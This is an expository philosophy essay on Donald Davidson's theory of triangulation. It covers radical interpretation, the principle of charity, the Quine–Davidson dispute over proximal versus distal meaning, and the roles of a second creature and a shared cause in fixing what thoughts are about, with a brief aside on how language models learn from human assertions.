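# Triangulation: whether shared causes in the world fix what speakers mean

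## Why a speaker's beliefs and meanings must be worked out together

Triangulation is a theory of how thoughts and words come to be about things. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) developed it in the last two decades of his life. Its central claim is that a creature's thoughts get their content when it and a second creature respond to each other and to a common cause in the world. Davidson came to the idea through the older problem of how anyone could find out what a speaker's words mean from only what she does and the circumstances in which she does it. He took over this problem from his teacher W. V. Quine.

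What people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, and an observer can see neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, an interpreter must know what a speaker believes to assign meanings to her utterances, and must know what her utterances mean to identify her beliefs.

Davidson's way into this circle is an attitude he called holding true. A speaker holds a sentence true if she believes that it is true. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig (2011) explains in *Donald Davidson* that this attitude is a good place to start because an observer can know that someone holds a sentence true without knowing what it means or which belief lies behind it. For example, when two strangers argue in a foreign language, a nod or a readiness to act on a remark shows that a person accepts it, even to an observer who doesn't understand the remark. Davidson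 assumed that an interpreter could get such knowledge from more basic facts about behaviour, and that for most of a speaker's beliefs, she holds true some sentence that expresses the belief.

The notebook contains sentences, each with the circumstances in which the speaker accepts it. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, uses a speaker named Karla to show how little such a record reveals. Suppose the interpreter has established a regularity of this form:

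> Other things being equal, Karla holds sentence *s* true if and only if *p*.

Here *p* is some condition in Karla's surroundings, such as that it is raining. Suppose too that the regularity is lawlike, meaning that it covers unobserved cases as well as those in the notebook. If it had rained last Tuesday, for example, Karla would have accepted *s* then. The interpreter could hardly have better evidence of this kind, but still can't tell from it what Karla believes when it rains or what *s* means. Karla accepts *s* because of what she believes together with what she knows *s* to mean, and the regularity describes only the resulting acceptance.

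The obvious reading is that *s* means that it is raining, and that Karla believes it is raining whenever it is. But *s* could also mean that the river god is angry, if Karla believes he is angry when and only when it rains. Or *s* could mean that the sky is clear, if Karla is wrong about the weather every time.

Nearly any dictionary fits the record, given suitable beliefs. If a proposed dictionary assigns the meaning *M*(*s*) to each sentence *s*, the interpreter can credit Karla, at each moment, with believing *M*(*s*) if she then holds *s* true and with not believing it otherwise. The dictionary and these beliefs together reproduce the notebook exactly. The only restriction is that the dictionary must not give two sentences the same meaning when Karla accepts only one of them. More observation does not help much, because each new entry adds a belief that the interpreter is free to adjust.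 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* includes Davidson's own image of holding true as a "vector of two forces", neither of which can be recovered from the resultant alone.

### Radical interpretation and charity

Davidson used the term "radical interpretation" for working out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together, with no dictionary, translator or prior knowledge of either. He modelled it on a thought experiment by Quine, in which a field linguist meets speakers of an unknown language. According to Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Davidson hoped to clarify meaning by asking what knowledge would let someone understand another person's speech, and what evidence far enough removed from the notion of meaning could support that knowledge.

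On Davidson's view, someone could interpret a speaker by knowing a theory that states the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. For example, a theory for German would state that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The theory has to generate these statements for infinitely many sentences from a finite stock of words and rules, since speakers with finite minds can understand them. This requirement helps rule out incorrect theories. "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is also correct, because snow is white and grass is green. But a theory that derives this statement by treating "Schnee" as a word for grass will wrongly count "Das ist Schnee" as false when somebody says it while pointing at a snowdrift.

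The interpreter's evidence is a record like Karla's, and Quine's best-known example shows how she gets from the record to the theory. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The interpreter notes that he holds "Gavagai" true on Saturday at noon, with a rabbit in view. After enough occasions like this, she concludes that speakers of his language hold "Gavagai" true when and only when they can see a rabbit. From this she infers that "Gavagai" *is* true, in a speaker's mouth, when and only when the speaker can see a rabbit. Karla's case blocks this last inference. Jonathan Ellis likewise argues in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that unless the interpreter has some reason to think the speaker believes a rabbit is nearby, she has little reason to think "Gavagai" has anything to do with rabbits.

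So she needs an assumption from outside the notebook. Ellis traces Davidson's strategy to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who dealt with a similar problem in the theory of choice in the 1920s. Whether a person takes a bet depends on how likely she thinks she is to win and how much she wants the prize. Ramsey looked for an event that the bettor treats like a fair coin, which he could identify because she doesn't care which outcome carries the better prize. That gave him one probability, which he could use to measure how much she wants various things. From those measurements he could work out her other probabilities. Davidson likewise holds belief fixed and solves for meaning.

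The principle of charity, which Davidson later split in two, fixes belief. One part, the principle of correspondence, is the assumption that speakers are mostly right about what is around them. If Karla is mostly right about the weather, then on rainy days she believes that it is raining, and since those are the days on which she holds *s* true, *s* presumably means that it is raining. The interpreter can now get both the belief and the meaning from the condition *p* in the regularity. This works best for sentences about things in plain view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the further a sentence is from the speaker's situation, the more ways the speaker has of reasonably holding true something that the interpreter thinks false.

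The principle of coherence takes speakers to be largely rational and consistent. It helps an interpreter understand sentences that the speaker's surroundings don't settle, and it reveals the logical structure of the language. If Karla accepts a compound of two sentences just when she accepts each of them separately, the word that joins them is probably "and". Coherence also rules out most absurd dictionaries, since one picked at random would soon imply that Karla believes both that it is raining and that it is not. But it doesn't rule out a dictionary that swaps "wet" and "dry" throughout, if the interpreter also swaps Karla's desires to match. On this reading, she carries an umbrella in order to get wet and believes that umbrellas have that effect. Her beliefs are as consistent as before, but they include the belief that puddles are dry, so the interpreter needs the principle of correspondence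 to exclude this reading.

The two principles can also conflict. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, imagines someone who says "Lo, a rabbit" on seeing what his companion recognises as a hedgehog. The companion could decide that the speaker's word "rabbit" covers hedgehogs too, which would make his belief true. But the ordinary reading of the word has worked well on other occasions, and the speaker cannot see the animal's head from where he stands, so the smallest change to the overall theory is to say that he made a mistake. An interpreter keeps revising the meanings and beliefs attributed to a speaker, each in light of the other, until neither needs further revision.

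Davidson regarded charity as a requirement of interpretation, not a courtesy or a rule of thumb for getting started. He thought that a creature with no consistency in its behaviour has no thoughts to interpret, and that people can disagree about something only against a large background of agreement. Critics have still attacked the step from charity to meaning, including Ludwig and Ernest Lepore, who did so at length in 2005. Ludwig points out that Davidson's case for charity rests on its being necessary for radical interpretation to succeed. This may be the weak point in the argument, but the matter is not settled.

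 If an interpreter who uses charity still cannot single out what a speaker means, that case for charity lapses.

### Near and distant causes

Karla's regularity links her sentence to a condition in her surroundings, but her surroundings affect her only through a chain of events. Suppose she walks past a field, sees a cow and says "There's a cow". Light bounces off the cow, enters her eyes and sets off activity in her retinas and then her brain, and she speaks. The cow is the distal cause of her remark, the object in the world where the chain starts. The proximal cause is the stimulation of her retinas by the light.

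If cows regularly prompt the sentence, so do certain patterns of light, and the interpreter could write either one in place of *p*. Karla would be mostly right on either reading, whether about cows or about her own retinas. The principle of correspondence concerns what is around the speaker, so it assumes the distal reading, the one about cows, without justifying it. Davidson introduced triangulation to provide that justification.

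Choosing the cow commits Davidson to externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the thinker. In *Externalisms*, he distinguishes two forms of this view. The social form holds that the contents of thoughts depend on interaction with other thinkers. The perceptual form holds that certain thoughts are necessarily connected to the features of the world that make them true. He saw something right in both but thought each was incomplete without the other.

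Externalism implies that two people could be physically identical inside the skin and still have different thoughts, because they have lived among different things. If Karla had grown up among a different species that looks just like cows, the same brain state would have been a thought about that species. Davidson also concluded that nobody who speaks a language could be wrong about nearly everything around them, and he took this to answer scepticism about the external world.

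### Three questions

Davidson's arguments move quickly between three questions that are worth keeping separate. Does a system, whether a person, an animal or a machine, mean anything by its words? Can an observer find out what it means? Can the system find out what other speakers mean and believe?

Davidson thought that what speakers mean is much more closely connected with interpretation than ordinary cases suggest. Verheggen (2018), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, quotes a late remark of his that a speaker's meanings and thoughts are "not accidentally connected with what a competent interpreter can make of them". The author of a tablet in an undeciphered script meant something by it, though nobody now can tell what. This fits Davidson's view, because an interpreter who had lived alongside the scribe could have worked out what it meant. A program could sort recorded phone calls well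 by what the callers want, without meaning anything by the labels it prints. Davidson also held that only a creature able to interpret others has beliefs at all, so a system with no grasp of other speakers would mean nothing by its own words.

Ellis doubts that Davidson justified the link between having a belief and being open to interpretation. One can accept that a person has a belief exactly when an interpreter could attribute it to her, and still deny that this is all that having the belief consists in. On older views, a belief is an inner state, and whether anyone could detect it is a separate question. Ellis objects that Davidson's reflections on interpretation already assume these views are wrong, and so cannot support rejecting them. He does not argue that Davidson was wrong to reject them.

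Interpreting speakers is also a practical problem for AI, because language models learn from human writing. Much of that writing consists of assertions, and what an author asserts depends on both what the author believed and what the words meant. Suppose an old book says "The whale is a fish." The author may have been mistaken about whales, or may have used "fish" for anything that lives in the sea, in which case the sentence was true. A model can learn to predict the sentence without settling which. If it trains on text alone, it also can't look at the animal, as Davidson's interpreter can. And since writers lie, joke and copy, they don't always believe what they write. These difficulties matter if we want a model to report how things are, and some proposed AI designs try to represent what people assert separately from what is true. To correct the old book, a model would first have to work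 out whether the author was wrong about whales or only used "fish" more broadly. Other passages might help. If the author adds that whales breathe air and suckle their young, the author probably knew the animal well enough and was using the word in the broader sense.

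## Quine and Davidson on whether meaning attaches to stimulations or to things

An interpreter could pair Karla's "There's a cow" with the cow or with the light that reaches her retinas. In his official view, Quine paired sentences with stimulations. Davidson thought this was a mistake with serious consequences. They argued about it for decades and never agreed on what their disagreement was.

### Stimulus meaning

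Quine wanted an account of meaning that a natural scientist could use, so he rejected the idea that a sentence gets its meaning from a thought only the speaker can inspect. Greimann (2005), in *Davidson's Criticism of the Proximal Theory of Meaning*, traces Quine's alternative to his conviction that people learn a language entirely from others' public behavior and to the empiricist view that whatever they learn about the meanings of words rests ultimately on the senses. For Quine, the meaning of a sentence lay in the observations that would support or refute it, and he took an observation to be a physical event at the sense organs.

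Quine called this stimulus meaning. Suppose a linguist shows a speaker an empty field and asks "Gavagai?", and the speaker dissents. A rabbit then runs past, the linguist asks again, and the speaker assents. The stimulation from the rabbit prompted the change, so it belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of "Gavagai", the class of all stimulations that would prompt the speaker's assent in this way. The negative stimulus meaning is the class of those that would prompt his dissent. The stimulus meaning of the sentence, for that speaker at that time, is the pair of these classes.

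In translating "Gavagai" as "Rabbit", Quine wrote, "it is stimulations that must be made to match, not animals". He accepted that a good fake rabbit prompts assent as well as a real one, because it produces the same stimulation, and that a real rabbit produces different stimulations depending on the angle and the light. He thought a translation was correct if the stimulations matched closely enough, but he didn't expect a perfect match. If a certain fly always hovers near rabbits, people who know this may assent on seeing the fly and a movement in the grass, while the linguist is still unsure.

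### The warthog argument

Davidson named this the proximal theory of meaning and set a distal theory against it. On the distal theory, two speakers' sentences have the same meaning when the same objects, events or situations cause both speakers to assent, and likewise for dissent. His main argument for preferring it appeared in "Meaning, Truth and Evidence" (1990), and it runs roughly as follows:

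1. Suppose that the proximal theory is true. Then a speaker's sentence means the same as an interpreter's if the same patterns of stimulation prompt assent to each.
2. Two people's senses could work differently. Imagine a man in whom a passing warthog produces exactly the stimulations that a rabbit produces in the interpreter.
3. When a warthog trots by, this man assents to "Gavagai".
4. Those stimulations would prompt the interpreter to assent to "Lo, a rabbit", so this is the correct translation of "Gavagai".
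5. There is no rabbit, only a warthog. The man, correctly interpreted, is wrong.
6. The same could hold for most of what he says about his surroundings. The interpreter would then understand him correctly and find him wrong about almost everything.
7. The man could interpret the interpreter in the same way, with equal right. Once each notices how wrong the other is, and why, neither has much reason to trust his own view of the world.

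Davidson thought the case was far from absurd. Astigmatism and deafness are mild versions of it, and he also imagined Martians who locate things by sonar and brains in vats whose stimulations come from a mad scientist. The distal theory avoids the problem. Warthogs prompt the man's assent to "Gavagai", so on this theory it means "Lo, a warthog", whatever is happening at his nerve endings.

This argument counts against the proximal theory only for someone who thinks such massive error is impossible. A sceptic could accept every step, including the last. Davidson can't rule out massive error by appealing to the principle of correspondence, because that principle assumes the distal reading.

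In *Externalisms*, Davidson made a simpler point that doesn't depend on fear of scepticism. A translator has no idea what patterns of stimulation the speaker is receiving, or even what patterns he is receiving himself. He translates by relying on things he perceives and assumes the speaker perceives too. This is awkward for Quine in particular, who held that linguistic meaning includes only what overt behaviour in observable circumstances reveals, because a translator can observe rabbits but not the firing of receptors.

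Someone who doesn't share Quine's view of meaning can resist this argument more easily, since how people find something out need not tell us what it consists in. In *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism*, Bergström suggests that a proximal theorist could take the linguist's hypothesis to be that, if she learned the native language fluently, "Gavagai" and "That's a rabbit" would have the same stimulus meaning for her. She might have to watch rabbits to support this hypothesis, but it would still be about stimulations.

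### Whether the speaker is really wrong

Greimann thinks the warthog argument fails at its fifth step. If stimulations fix what a sentence means, he argues, they also fix what makes it true. "Lo, a rabbit" is then true whenever the speaker receives a stimulation that belongs to its affirmative stimulus meaning. The man who sees the warthog receives such a stimulation, so he speaks truly. On Greimann's account, Davidson lets stimulations settle what the sentence means but then checks its truth against the animals. Some of Quine's remarks support Greimann. When the philosopher Barry Stroud worried that the world might be quite unlike what our senses lead us to believe, Quine answered that our theory requires only that the world produce the stimulations the theory leads us to expect.

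The reply rules out massive error, but it also rules out much ordinary error. A sentence's affirmative stimulus meaning includes every stimulation that would prompt the speaker to assent to it. So if his senses prompt him to say "Lo, a rabbit" in front of a stuffed toy, he is right.

Greimann himself rejects the proximal theory for a different reason. He thinks it leads to what he calls semantic solipsism, where the truth of "Snow is white" depends on the speaker's properties and not on snow. He borrows the point from the German logician Gottlob Frege, who used it against the view that words stand for ideas in the mind. If each person used "the Moon" for an idea of her own, one could say that the Moon is round and another that it isn't, and both could be right, because they would be talking about different things. Greimann allows that two speakers could share a meaning on the proximal theory,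 since the same type of stimulation can occur in both. But what makes the sentence true would still vary with the speaker, as it does with "I am hungry". When the interpreter looks at the warthog and says "That's no rabbit", she and the man would both be right and wouldn't even disagree, and science can't work that way.

The warthog argument applies if the proximal theorist says that rabbits make the sentence true, and if she says that stimulations do, she can no longer explain how speakers disagree. This dilemma seems stronger than Davidson's argument alone, since even a sceptic wants to be able to contradict people. It is less clear that Quine held the theory it refutes. He also wrote that "Snow is white" is true if and only if real snow is really white, which is a plainly distal condition. In *The Davidson*, a guide to the dispute, Marvan (2007) argues that Quine never meant stimulations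 to fix what sentences are about. On his reading, Quine used them to explain how communication works because brain states are too complicated and experiences too hard to describe.

### Cases on the other side

Bergström defends Quine by attacking the second step. A stimulus meaning, as he understands it, consists of sets of one person's own receptors, so two people can't share one. The man and the interpreter therefore never have the same stimulations in the required sense. This defense works for Quine's later formulations. But in *Word and Object* (1960), Quine wrote freely of the same stimulation in different people, and the warthog argument applies to that version.

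If stimulations are private, the proximal theorist needs some other way to say that two people mean the same. She might match one person's patterns of stimulation with different patterns in the other. Davidson objects that the interpreter's pattern corresponds to the native's only because rabbits cause both, so this would be "a distal theory in transparent disguise". Bergström instead identifies meaning with use. Two people mean the same by "It's raining" if they are disposed to assent to it and dissent from it on the same occasions, and each person's stimulus meaning determines when she is disposed to do so. He points out that this definition refers to neither receptors nor rain. He is right, but the definition makes his theory less proximal than he suggests, because stimulations explain each speaker's habits separately, while the comparison between speakers depends on occasions that both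 can witness.

His cases against the distal theory are more troublesome:

- **The lawn.** Someone looks out of the window and says "It's raining", but a neighbour is watering the grass. The cause of her remark is a hose, yet the sentence hasn't changed its meaning.
- **The spectacles.** A man learns "That's red" in the usual way. Later, a strange pair of spectacles makes green things produce the stimulations that red things used to produce, and he calls them red. The distal theory seems to imply that his word now means green. Bergström finds it more natural to say that it still means red and that he is wrong about the colours.

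Davidson can handle the lawn case by appealing to what usually causes the remark, and in *Externalisms* he does speak of the common cause of the most frequent cases. He can answer the spectacles case with his view that a word gets its meaning for a learner from the things present when she learns it, since this man learned "red" from red things. It is less clear what Davidson should say if the man wears the spectacles for thirty years. Bergström himself doubts that there would be a fact of the matter.

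Another eyewear case, which Marvan takes from Davidson, favours the distal theory because it seems to show that stimulations can change a great deal without affecting meaning. A person puts on goggles that reverse her view, so her stimulations become quite unlike those of everyone around her. After adjusting for some time, she talks to people as before, and nobody would say that her words have changed their meanings.

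Bergström's argument about evidence is stronger. Davidson held that only a belief can be evidence for another belief, so a stimulation may cause the belief that it is raining but can't justify it. Bergström imagines that someone manipulates his nerve endings by remote control, giving him the same stimulation that rain would. He thinks his mistaken belief that it was raining would be justified, because he would be using the sentence "It's raining" exactly as he had learned to. If the manipulation bypassed his nerve endings and acted deeper in his nervous system, he thinks the same belief would be unjustified. Davidson would reject these verdicts. But even if they are right, they concern what justifies a belief, not what "It's raining" means, so one could accept them and still hold the distal theory of meaning.

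### Quine's later position

Quine himself moved in roughly this direction. As early as 1965 he saw that matching stimulations across people requires their receptors to correspond, which is implausible and, he added, surely ought not to matter. In 1981 he redefined observation sentences, the sentences most directly tied to the senses, for one speaker at a time. A sentence is observational for a speaker if she gives the same verdict on it whenever the same set of her receptors fires. By 1990 he had added a condition for groups, that all the members would agree on the verdict when they witness the occasion. We judge what counts as witnessing it by imagining ourselves in the other person's position. Quine called this ability empathy and thought that parents and field linguists both rely on it. He described his view as intermediate between his old one and Davidson's.

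Quine still had to explain why people with different receptors agree so reliably. In the 1990s he answered that natural selection had produced a "pre-established harmony" between their standards of similarity. He thought these standards were testable. An experimenter rewards a subject for a move under one stimulation and penalises the same move under another, somewhat similar one. She then presents a third stimulation that lies between them. If the subject makes the move again, the third is more similar, for him, to the first than to the second. People with parallel standards will sort rabbits from other things in much the same way, even if no two of them have matching nerve endings.

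In 1993 Quine wrote that his position in semantics was "as distal as" Davidson's. Scholars disagree about how much this conceded. Marvan takes the remark literally. Vilardo (2022), in *Between the Proximal and the Distal*, finds both theories in *Word and Object* and argues that Davidson's criticism was one of the main reasons for Quine's later changes. Quine's own account supports her, since he credited his conversations with Davidson with moving him to the intermediate position, though his worry about receptors came much earlier. Vilardo doubts that Quine fully adopted Davidson's view. On Quine's later view, rabbits still cause people to assent, but he doesn't use them to explain what gives a sentence its content. He was interested in how people get from stimulations to scientific theories, and he thought a fully objective science of meaning was impossible.

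Pearson, in *Distinguishing W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson*, quotes Davidson as saying in 1999 that his and Quine's views on stimulation in translation "have converged", though Davidson still couldn't reconcile Quine's theory of knowledge with his own externalism. By then Quine had stopped defending the claim that a correct translation preserves stimulus meaning, but he hadn't replaced it with another account of content.

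### Which distal cause?

The distal theory is incomplete, however, because it doesn't specify which link in the causal chain a thought or word is about. This is the distance problem. Bergström notes that the chain behind "Gavagai" extends back past the rabbit to whatever startled it and to its parents. If we define the distal cause as the thing the sentence is about, we need to know what the sentence is about before we can find the cause. He suggests choosing the nearest event in the chain that is publicly observable and salient, and Davidson too appealed to what is salient for speakers and their interpreters. But this makes the choice depend on what these people already find noticeable. Davidson raised the same difficulty for Tyler Burge, another externalist, who held that a perceptual belief is about its normal cause. Davidson objected that the normal cause could be anything from the stimulation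 of nerve endings to the big bang.

Even if we found the right link in the causal chain, we would still face the aspect problem of which feature of the cause matters. Yesterday's rain and today's are different events, so for "It's raining" to mean the same thing on both days, it must go with a kind of event. Bergström asks what makes two events the same kind. If the answer is that speakers respond to them with the same words, then speakers' habits play the role in fixing meaning that the distal theory gave to the world. The same question arises when a rabbit runs past, since it is also an animal and a furry thing. Davidson responded to both problems by bringing in a second creature.

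## Davidson's triangle: two creatures and a common cause

Davidson never wrote an article solely about triangulation, as James points out in *Triangulating Triangulation*, so readers must assemble the argument from several essays. Most of them appear in Davidson's *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). He introduced the idea in "Rational Animals" (1982), developed it in "Epistemology Externalized" and "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (both 1991) and "The Second Person" (1992), and gave one of the fullest versions in "Externalisms" (2001).

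### One creature and a cow

If a creature that had never interacted with another grunted whenever a cow came near, an observer would naturally say that it was responding to cows and that any thought the grunt expressed was about cows. Davidson asks what entitles the observer to say this. He thinks the cause of the grunt is "doubly indeterminate", in distance and in what he calls width.

The distance problem applies here because the creature could be responding to the cow or to activity in its own retinas. In one respect the retinal activity is the better candidate, since the right activity would make the creature grunt even with no cow in the field, while a cow hidden behind a hedge would not. Davidson makes the same point in "The Second Person" about a dog that salivates when a bell rings. Air vibrating in the same way near the dog's ears would make it salivate even without the bell.

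One might reply that cows are a simple kind of thing, while the patterns of light they produce vary too much to group simply. Burge similarly said that bringing in such patterns would make the content of a thought very complicated to describe. Davidson asks for whom it would be complicated. The patterns do have something in common, since they all make the creature grunt. People find cows easier to group together than patterns of light, but that is a fact about people. We say that the dog responds to the bell because bells are what we notice.

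The aspect problem is about which feature of the cause the creature is responding to, since a cow is also an animal and a source of milk. Looking for the feature that is present whenever the creature responds in the same way requires a standard for which responses count as the same, because no two grunts are exactly alike. Davidson argues in "Three Varieties of Knowledge" that the creature's responses can't supply this standard, because they are the things being sorted. The observer supplies it, so she relies on her own sense of similarity twice, once for the grunts and once for the cows. She can describe the creature this way, but she can't explain what makes a thought a thought about cows, because the explanation already uses her concept of a cow.

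Davidson wrote that without a second creature responding to the first, "there can be no answer ..." of what the first is responding to. He thought the first creature would then have nothing definite in mind, not just nothing an observer could discover. Ludwig traces this strong claim to Davidson's view that an observer must in principle be able to recover all the facts about what someone thinks and means. The claim therefore depends on the link between thought and interpretation that Ellis doubts Davidson justified.

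### Adding the second creature

Suppose two creatures, A and B, each group things in the minimal sense of responding to some of them in similar ways. A's responses don't have to resemble B's. When something frightening appears, A may run while B cowers. But a certain kind of response in A must keep occurring at the same times and places as a certain kind in B. We can then ask what causes both. Suppose both creatures are looking at a cow. Davidson points out that they share the cow, but not retinas, brain activity or even the particular light that reaches their eyes. If we draw a line from each creature in the direction it is looking, the lines cross at the cow.

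So far only an onlooker could use this fact. Davidson therefore adds that each creature notices the other's responses and associates them with things it perceives.

In "Externalisms", Davidson imagines watching a lioness stalk a gazelle. He takes her to be responding to the gazelle because she changes course when it does, but he picked out the gazelle because it caught his own attention. When a second lioness joins the hunt, he can look for a common cause of what both lionesses do at the same places and times, so he depends less on his own choice. If one of them responds differently on some occasion, he can also say that she has made a mistake. The lionesses can't yet distinguish correct responses from mistaken ones themselves. They come closer to doing so when they cooperate to corner the gazelle, each watching it and noting how the other responds when it turns. Davidson holds that a triangle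 of this kind is necessary for concepts, thought and language.

The example still depends partly on an onlooker. Davidson has to group what one lioness does with what the other does, and he describes the shared cause as what *he* takes to be salient for both. But his sense of similarity is no longer the only one involved, because each lioness also treats some of the other's movements as alike. The argument also requires the shared cause to be a single thing, and critics deny that it is.

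Triangulation works only between creatures that are enough alike. If B heard no similarity between one of A's grunts and the next, or did not group cows together, B could never connect the grunts with cows. James thinks that most commentators overlook these inborn standards of similarity. On his reading, the standards lead two creatures to respond to the same cow, and Davidson never meant the triangle to select the cow from a list of candidate causes. He is right that the standards are important, but his claim about the triangle is hard to reconcile with "Externalisms", where Davidson says that introducing another perceiver makes it possible to locate the relevant cause.

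Sounds can take the place of running and cowering. Suppose A says "Cow" when a cow appears and B says "Vache". Each comes to associate cows with the other's sound. Each can then learn of a cow by seeing it or by hearing the other, which Davidson calls having a "double take on the world". This is useful to animals. Some monkeys make different sounds for eagles, snakes and lions, and the monkeys that hear them hide, run or climb a tree even if they haven't seen the danger.

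A and B don't need to make the same sounds. In an interpretation of Ludwig Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke had suggested that a speaker uses a word correctly if she uses it as others do. Davidson thought this requirement was too strong. Two people could understand each other even if one spoke only Sherpa and the other only English, as long as each could make sense of what the other said.

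### The fake cow

Suppose that a crowd of creatures says "Cow" whenever a cow appears. Someone then puts a fake cow in the field, and only one creature says "Cow". Davidson points out that we have observed only a difference in dispositions, which doesn't show that this creature has made a mistake. The crowd says "Cow" in front of cows, while this creature says it in front of cows and fakes, and there is nothing wrong with a word that covers both. The crowd's agreement doesn't make the crowd right either, because creatures can respond alike without following a rule, as sunflowers do when they all turn towards the sun.

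Davidson says that disagreement between the two creatures allows for error but does not explain it. Their responses match in most cases and differ in a few. The words "right" and "wrong" could mark this contrast if there were anyone to use them. He holds that a solitary creature has no such contrast to mark, but his critics dispute this.

In the triangle, the creatures can notice the contrast for themselves. Suppose A sees the fake from across the field and says "Cow". B, who is standing next to it, hears the word, expects a cow and finds painted boards. B can adjust to this without any idea of error. It might rely less on A's calls, or expect either a cow or boards next time. To think that A was *wrong*, B would have to understand that "Cow" can be false even though A said it, and that B's own word can be false too. Davidson concedes that the triangle also leaves open which of the two is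 wrong, and says he only wanted to make sense of there being a standard, not to identify it.

He does mention one way a creature's behaviour shows that it grasps error. The creature is willing to change its mind because the new view fits better with further observations, and not just because others disagree. If A walks around the fake cow, sees the wooden props and takes back the word while everyone else is still saying it, A is not just agreeing with the others.

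Davidson argues that a child can't be wrong about the first things she learns to call "cow", because those things give the word its meaning for her. If her teacher mistakes fake cows for real ones and uses them to teach her the word, then the word as she uses it applies to fakes, whatever the rest of society means by it. She can misapply the word only after it has acquired a meaning for her. Davidson thought this was a large part of the lesson of externalism, and that it explained why people can't be generally mistaken about the kinds of things they learned to recognise in this way.

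### Primitive and linguistic triangulation

The lionesses and the monkeys are engaged in what Verheggen calls primitive triangulation, in which two creatures without language respond to the same thing and to each other's responses. In linguistic triangulation, two speakers communicate about something they both perceive. A teacher and a child who has begun to grasp that she can be wrong do this, as do a radical interpreter and the person she is trying to understand.

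Davidson was not always consistent about where primitive triangulation begins. In "The Emergence of Thought" (1997), he finds its simplest form in a school of fish, where each fish responds almost instantly to the movements of the others. In "Externalisms", he says that swimming or flying in formation adds nothing important, and that the significant step comes when a creature associates the others' responses with things in the world. The later version fits the argument better, because triangulation requires something in the world that both creatures respond to.

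Primitive triangulation can be very sophisticated. Davidson describes an African bird that craves honey but can't break into a hive. When it finds one, it leads human honey-hunters there by the direction and length of its flights, corrects them if they go off course, and shares the honey once they open the hive. Davidson still sees no reason to credit the bird with beliefs or intentions, because nothing it does suggests that it has the idea of a false belief or of an intention it failed to carry out.

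In "The Second Person" Davidson explains why he thinks language must be added to the triangle. If the triangle is to help A think about cows, A must be aware of it, which means knowing that B is responding to the same thing. He argues that A can know this only by knowing that B has the same thing in mind, and B must know the same about A. Two creatures can know this much about each other's thoughts only if they communicate.

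Davidson therefore claims that triangulation is necessary but not sufficient for thought, since animals triangulate and he doesn't credit them with thoughts. He admits that "language" is an unhelpful answer to what else is needed, because anything with a language obviously thinks, but he doesn't expect a better one. A full list of conditions that mentioned neither thought nor meaning would reduce them to something else, which he believes is impossible. So he claims only that *if* A has a thought, the shared cause is a good indication of what the thought is about, not that A's "Cow" means whatever causes A and B to respond.

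A speaker does not have to triangulate on everything she can talk about. Davidson gives the example of someone who has only read about guanacos, which are relatives of the llama. She can think about them because she has other words, such as "animal" and "camel". But her words must eventually lead back to things she has encountered directly, and on his view she must have shared some of those encounters with other people.

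### Content and objective truth

In "The Emergence of Thought", Davidson says that without the triangle we couldn't account for two features of thought. The first is that thoughts about the world have a particular content, so a thought can be about cows rather than retinas. The second is that thoughts are objective. They are true or false whatever the thinker believes, and the thinker knows this. Davidson therefore uses triangulation both to locate the content of thoughts and to supply the idea of objective truth.

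When he first introduced triangulation, in "Rational Animals", Davidson gave it only the second job. His argument starts from surprise. Suppose a man believes he has a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds nothing. Davidson argues that to be surprised, the man must notice that what he believed was false, which requires a belief about a belief. Merely ceasing to believe in the coin is not enough. Davidson thinks that no creature could have beliefs unless it could be surprised in this way. It follows that any creature with beliefs has the concept of belief. And since a belief can be wrong, such a creature also has the idea of a world that doesn't depend on what it believes.

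Davidson then asks how a creature could come by this idea. Communication would be enough. To disagree about whether the coin is in the pocket, two people must be thinking of the same coin and pocket, and each must take the other to be doing so. But his conclusion requires communication to be the only way to get the idea, and he wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this."

Davidson offered an analogy for how objectivity arises. If he were bolted to the earth, he could tell in which direction many objects lay but not how far away they were, and he could give no content to the question of where they were. If he could move, he could look at an object from two places and work out its distance, as surveyors do. He suggested that objectivity comes from a similar triangulation, in which a second person provides the other viewpoint and language is the baseline between them. The weakness of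 the analogy is that someone who can move can work out the distance without a second person.

The triangle in "Rational Animals" is a metaphor for how people get the idea of objective truth. In the essays from around 1990, it is closer to a literal description of two creatures looking at a cow, and Davidson uses it to explain what their thoughts are about. Ludwig treats these as two arguments with different premises. The argument about objective truth depends on the claim that a creature can have the concept of error only if communication has given it occasion to apply that concept. The argument about content depends on the claim that two creatures' responses single out a cause that one creature's responses do not. On this reading, either argument could fail without affecting the other.

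### Verheggen's unified reading

Verheggen argues that the two jobs can't be separated. Even if we can say that the lionesses are responding to the gazelle and not to their own retinas, she says, primitive triangulation doesn't settle whether they are responding to it as a gazelle, as prey or as something that runs. She thinks the distance problem was never serious, since we can rightly describe even a solitary animal as responding to things around it. She thinks the problem that matters is the aspect problem, and that more responses of the same kind won't solve it, however many creatures produce them.

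Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Things resemble each other in endless ways, so the world alone doesn't determine which of them belong together under a word. Speakers have to settle this.
2. To settle it, a speaker must be able to distinguish between things that are the same and things that merely seem the same to her. Otherwise anything that she calls a cow will count as one, and her word will have no conditions of correct use.
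3. To draw this distinction is to have the idea of objective truth.
4. A solitary creature has only its own point of view, so it can't draw the distinction. Two speakers can, because they can disagree about what is in front of them and settle the matter in a way that isn't simply up to either of them.
5. So nobody's words have a definite content unless she has the idea of objective truth, and she gets both through linguistic triangulation.

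In "Epistemology Externalized", Davidson imagines a speaker who says "Raton" whenever a mouse appears, and who then says it on seeing a skilfully made mechanical mouse. The interpreter has to decide whether the word covers mechanical mice or the speaker has made a mistake. She can show him the mechanism inside and see how he responds. If he takes the word back, that is evidence that he meant it only for real mice and was wrong. If he sticks to it, his word probably covers both. On Verheggen's account, speakers work out together what it takes for a word to apply to something, but whether a particular thing meets that condition is not up to them.

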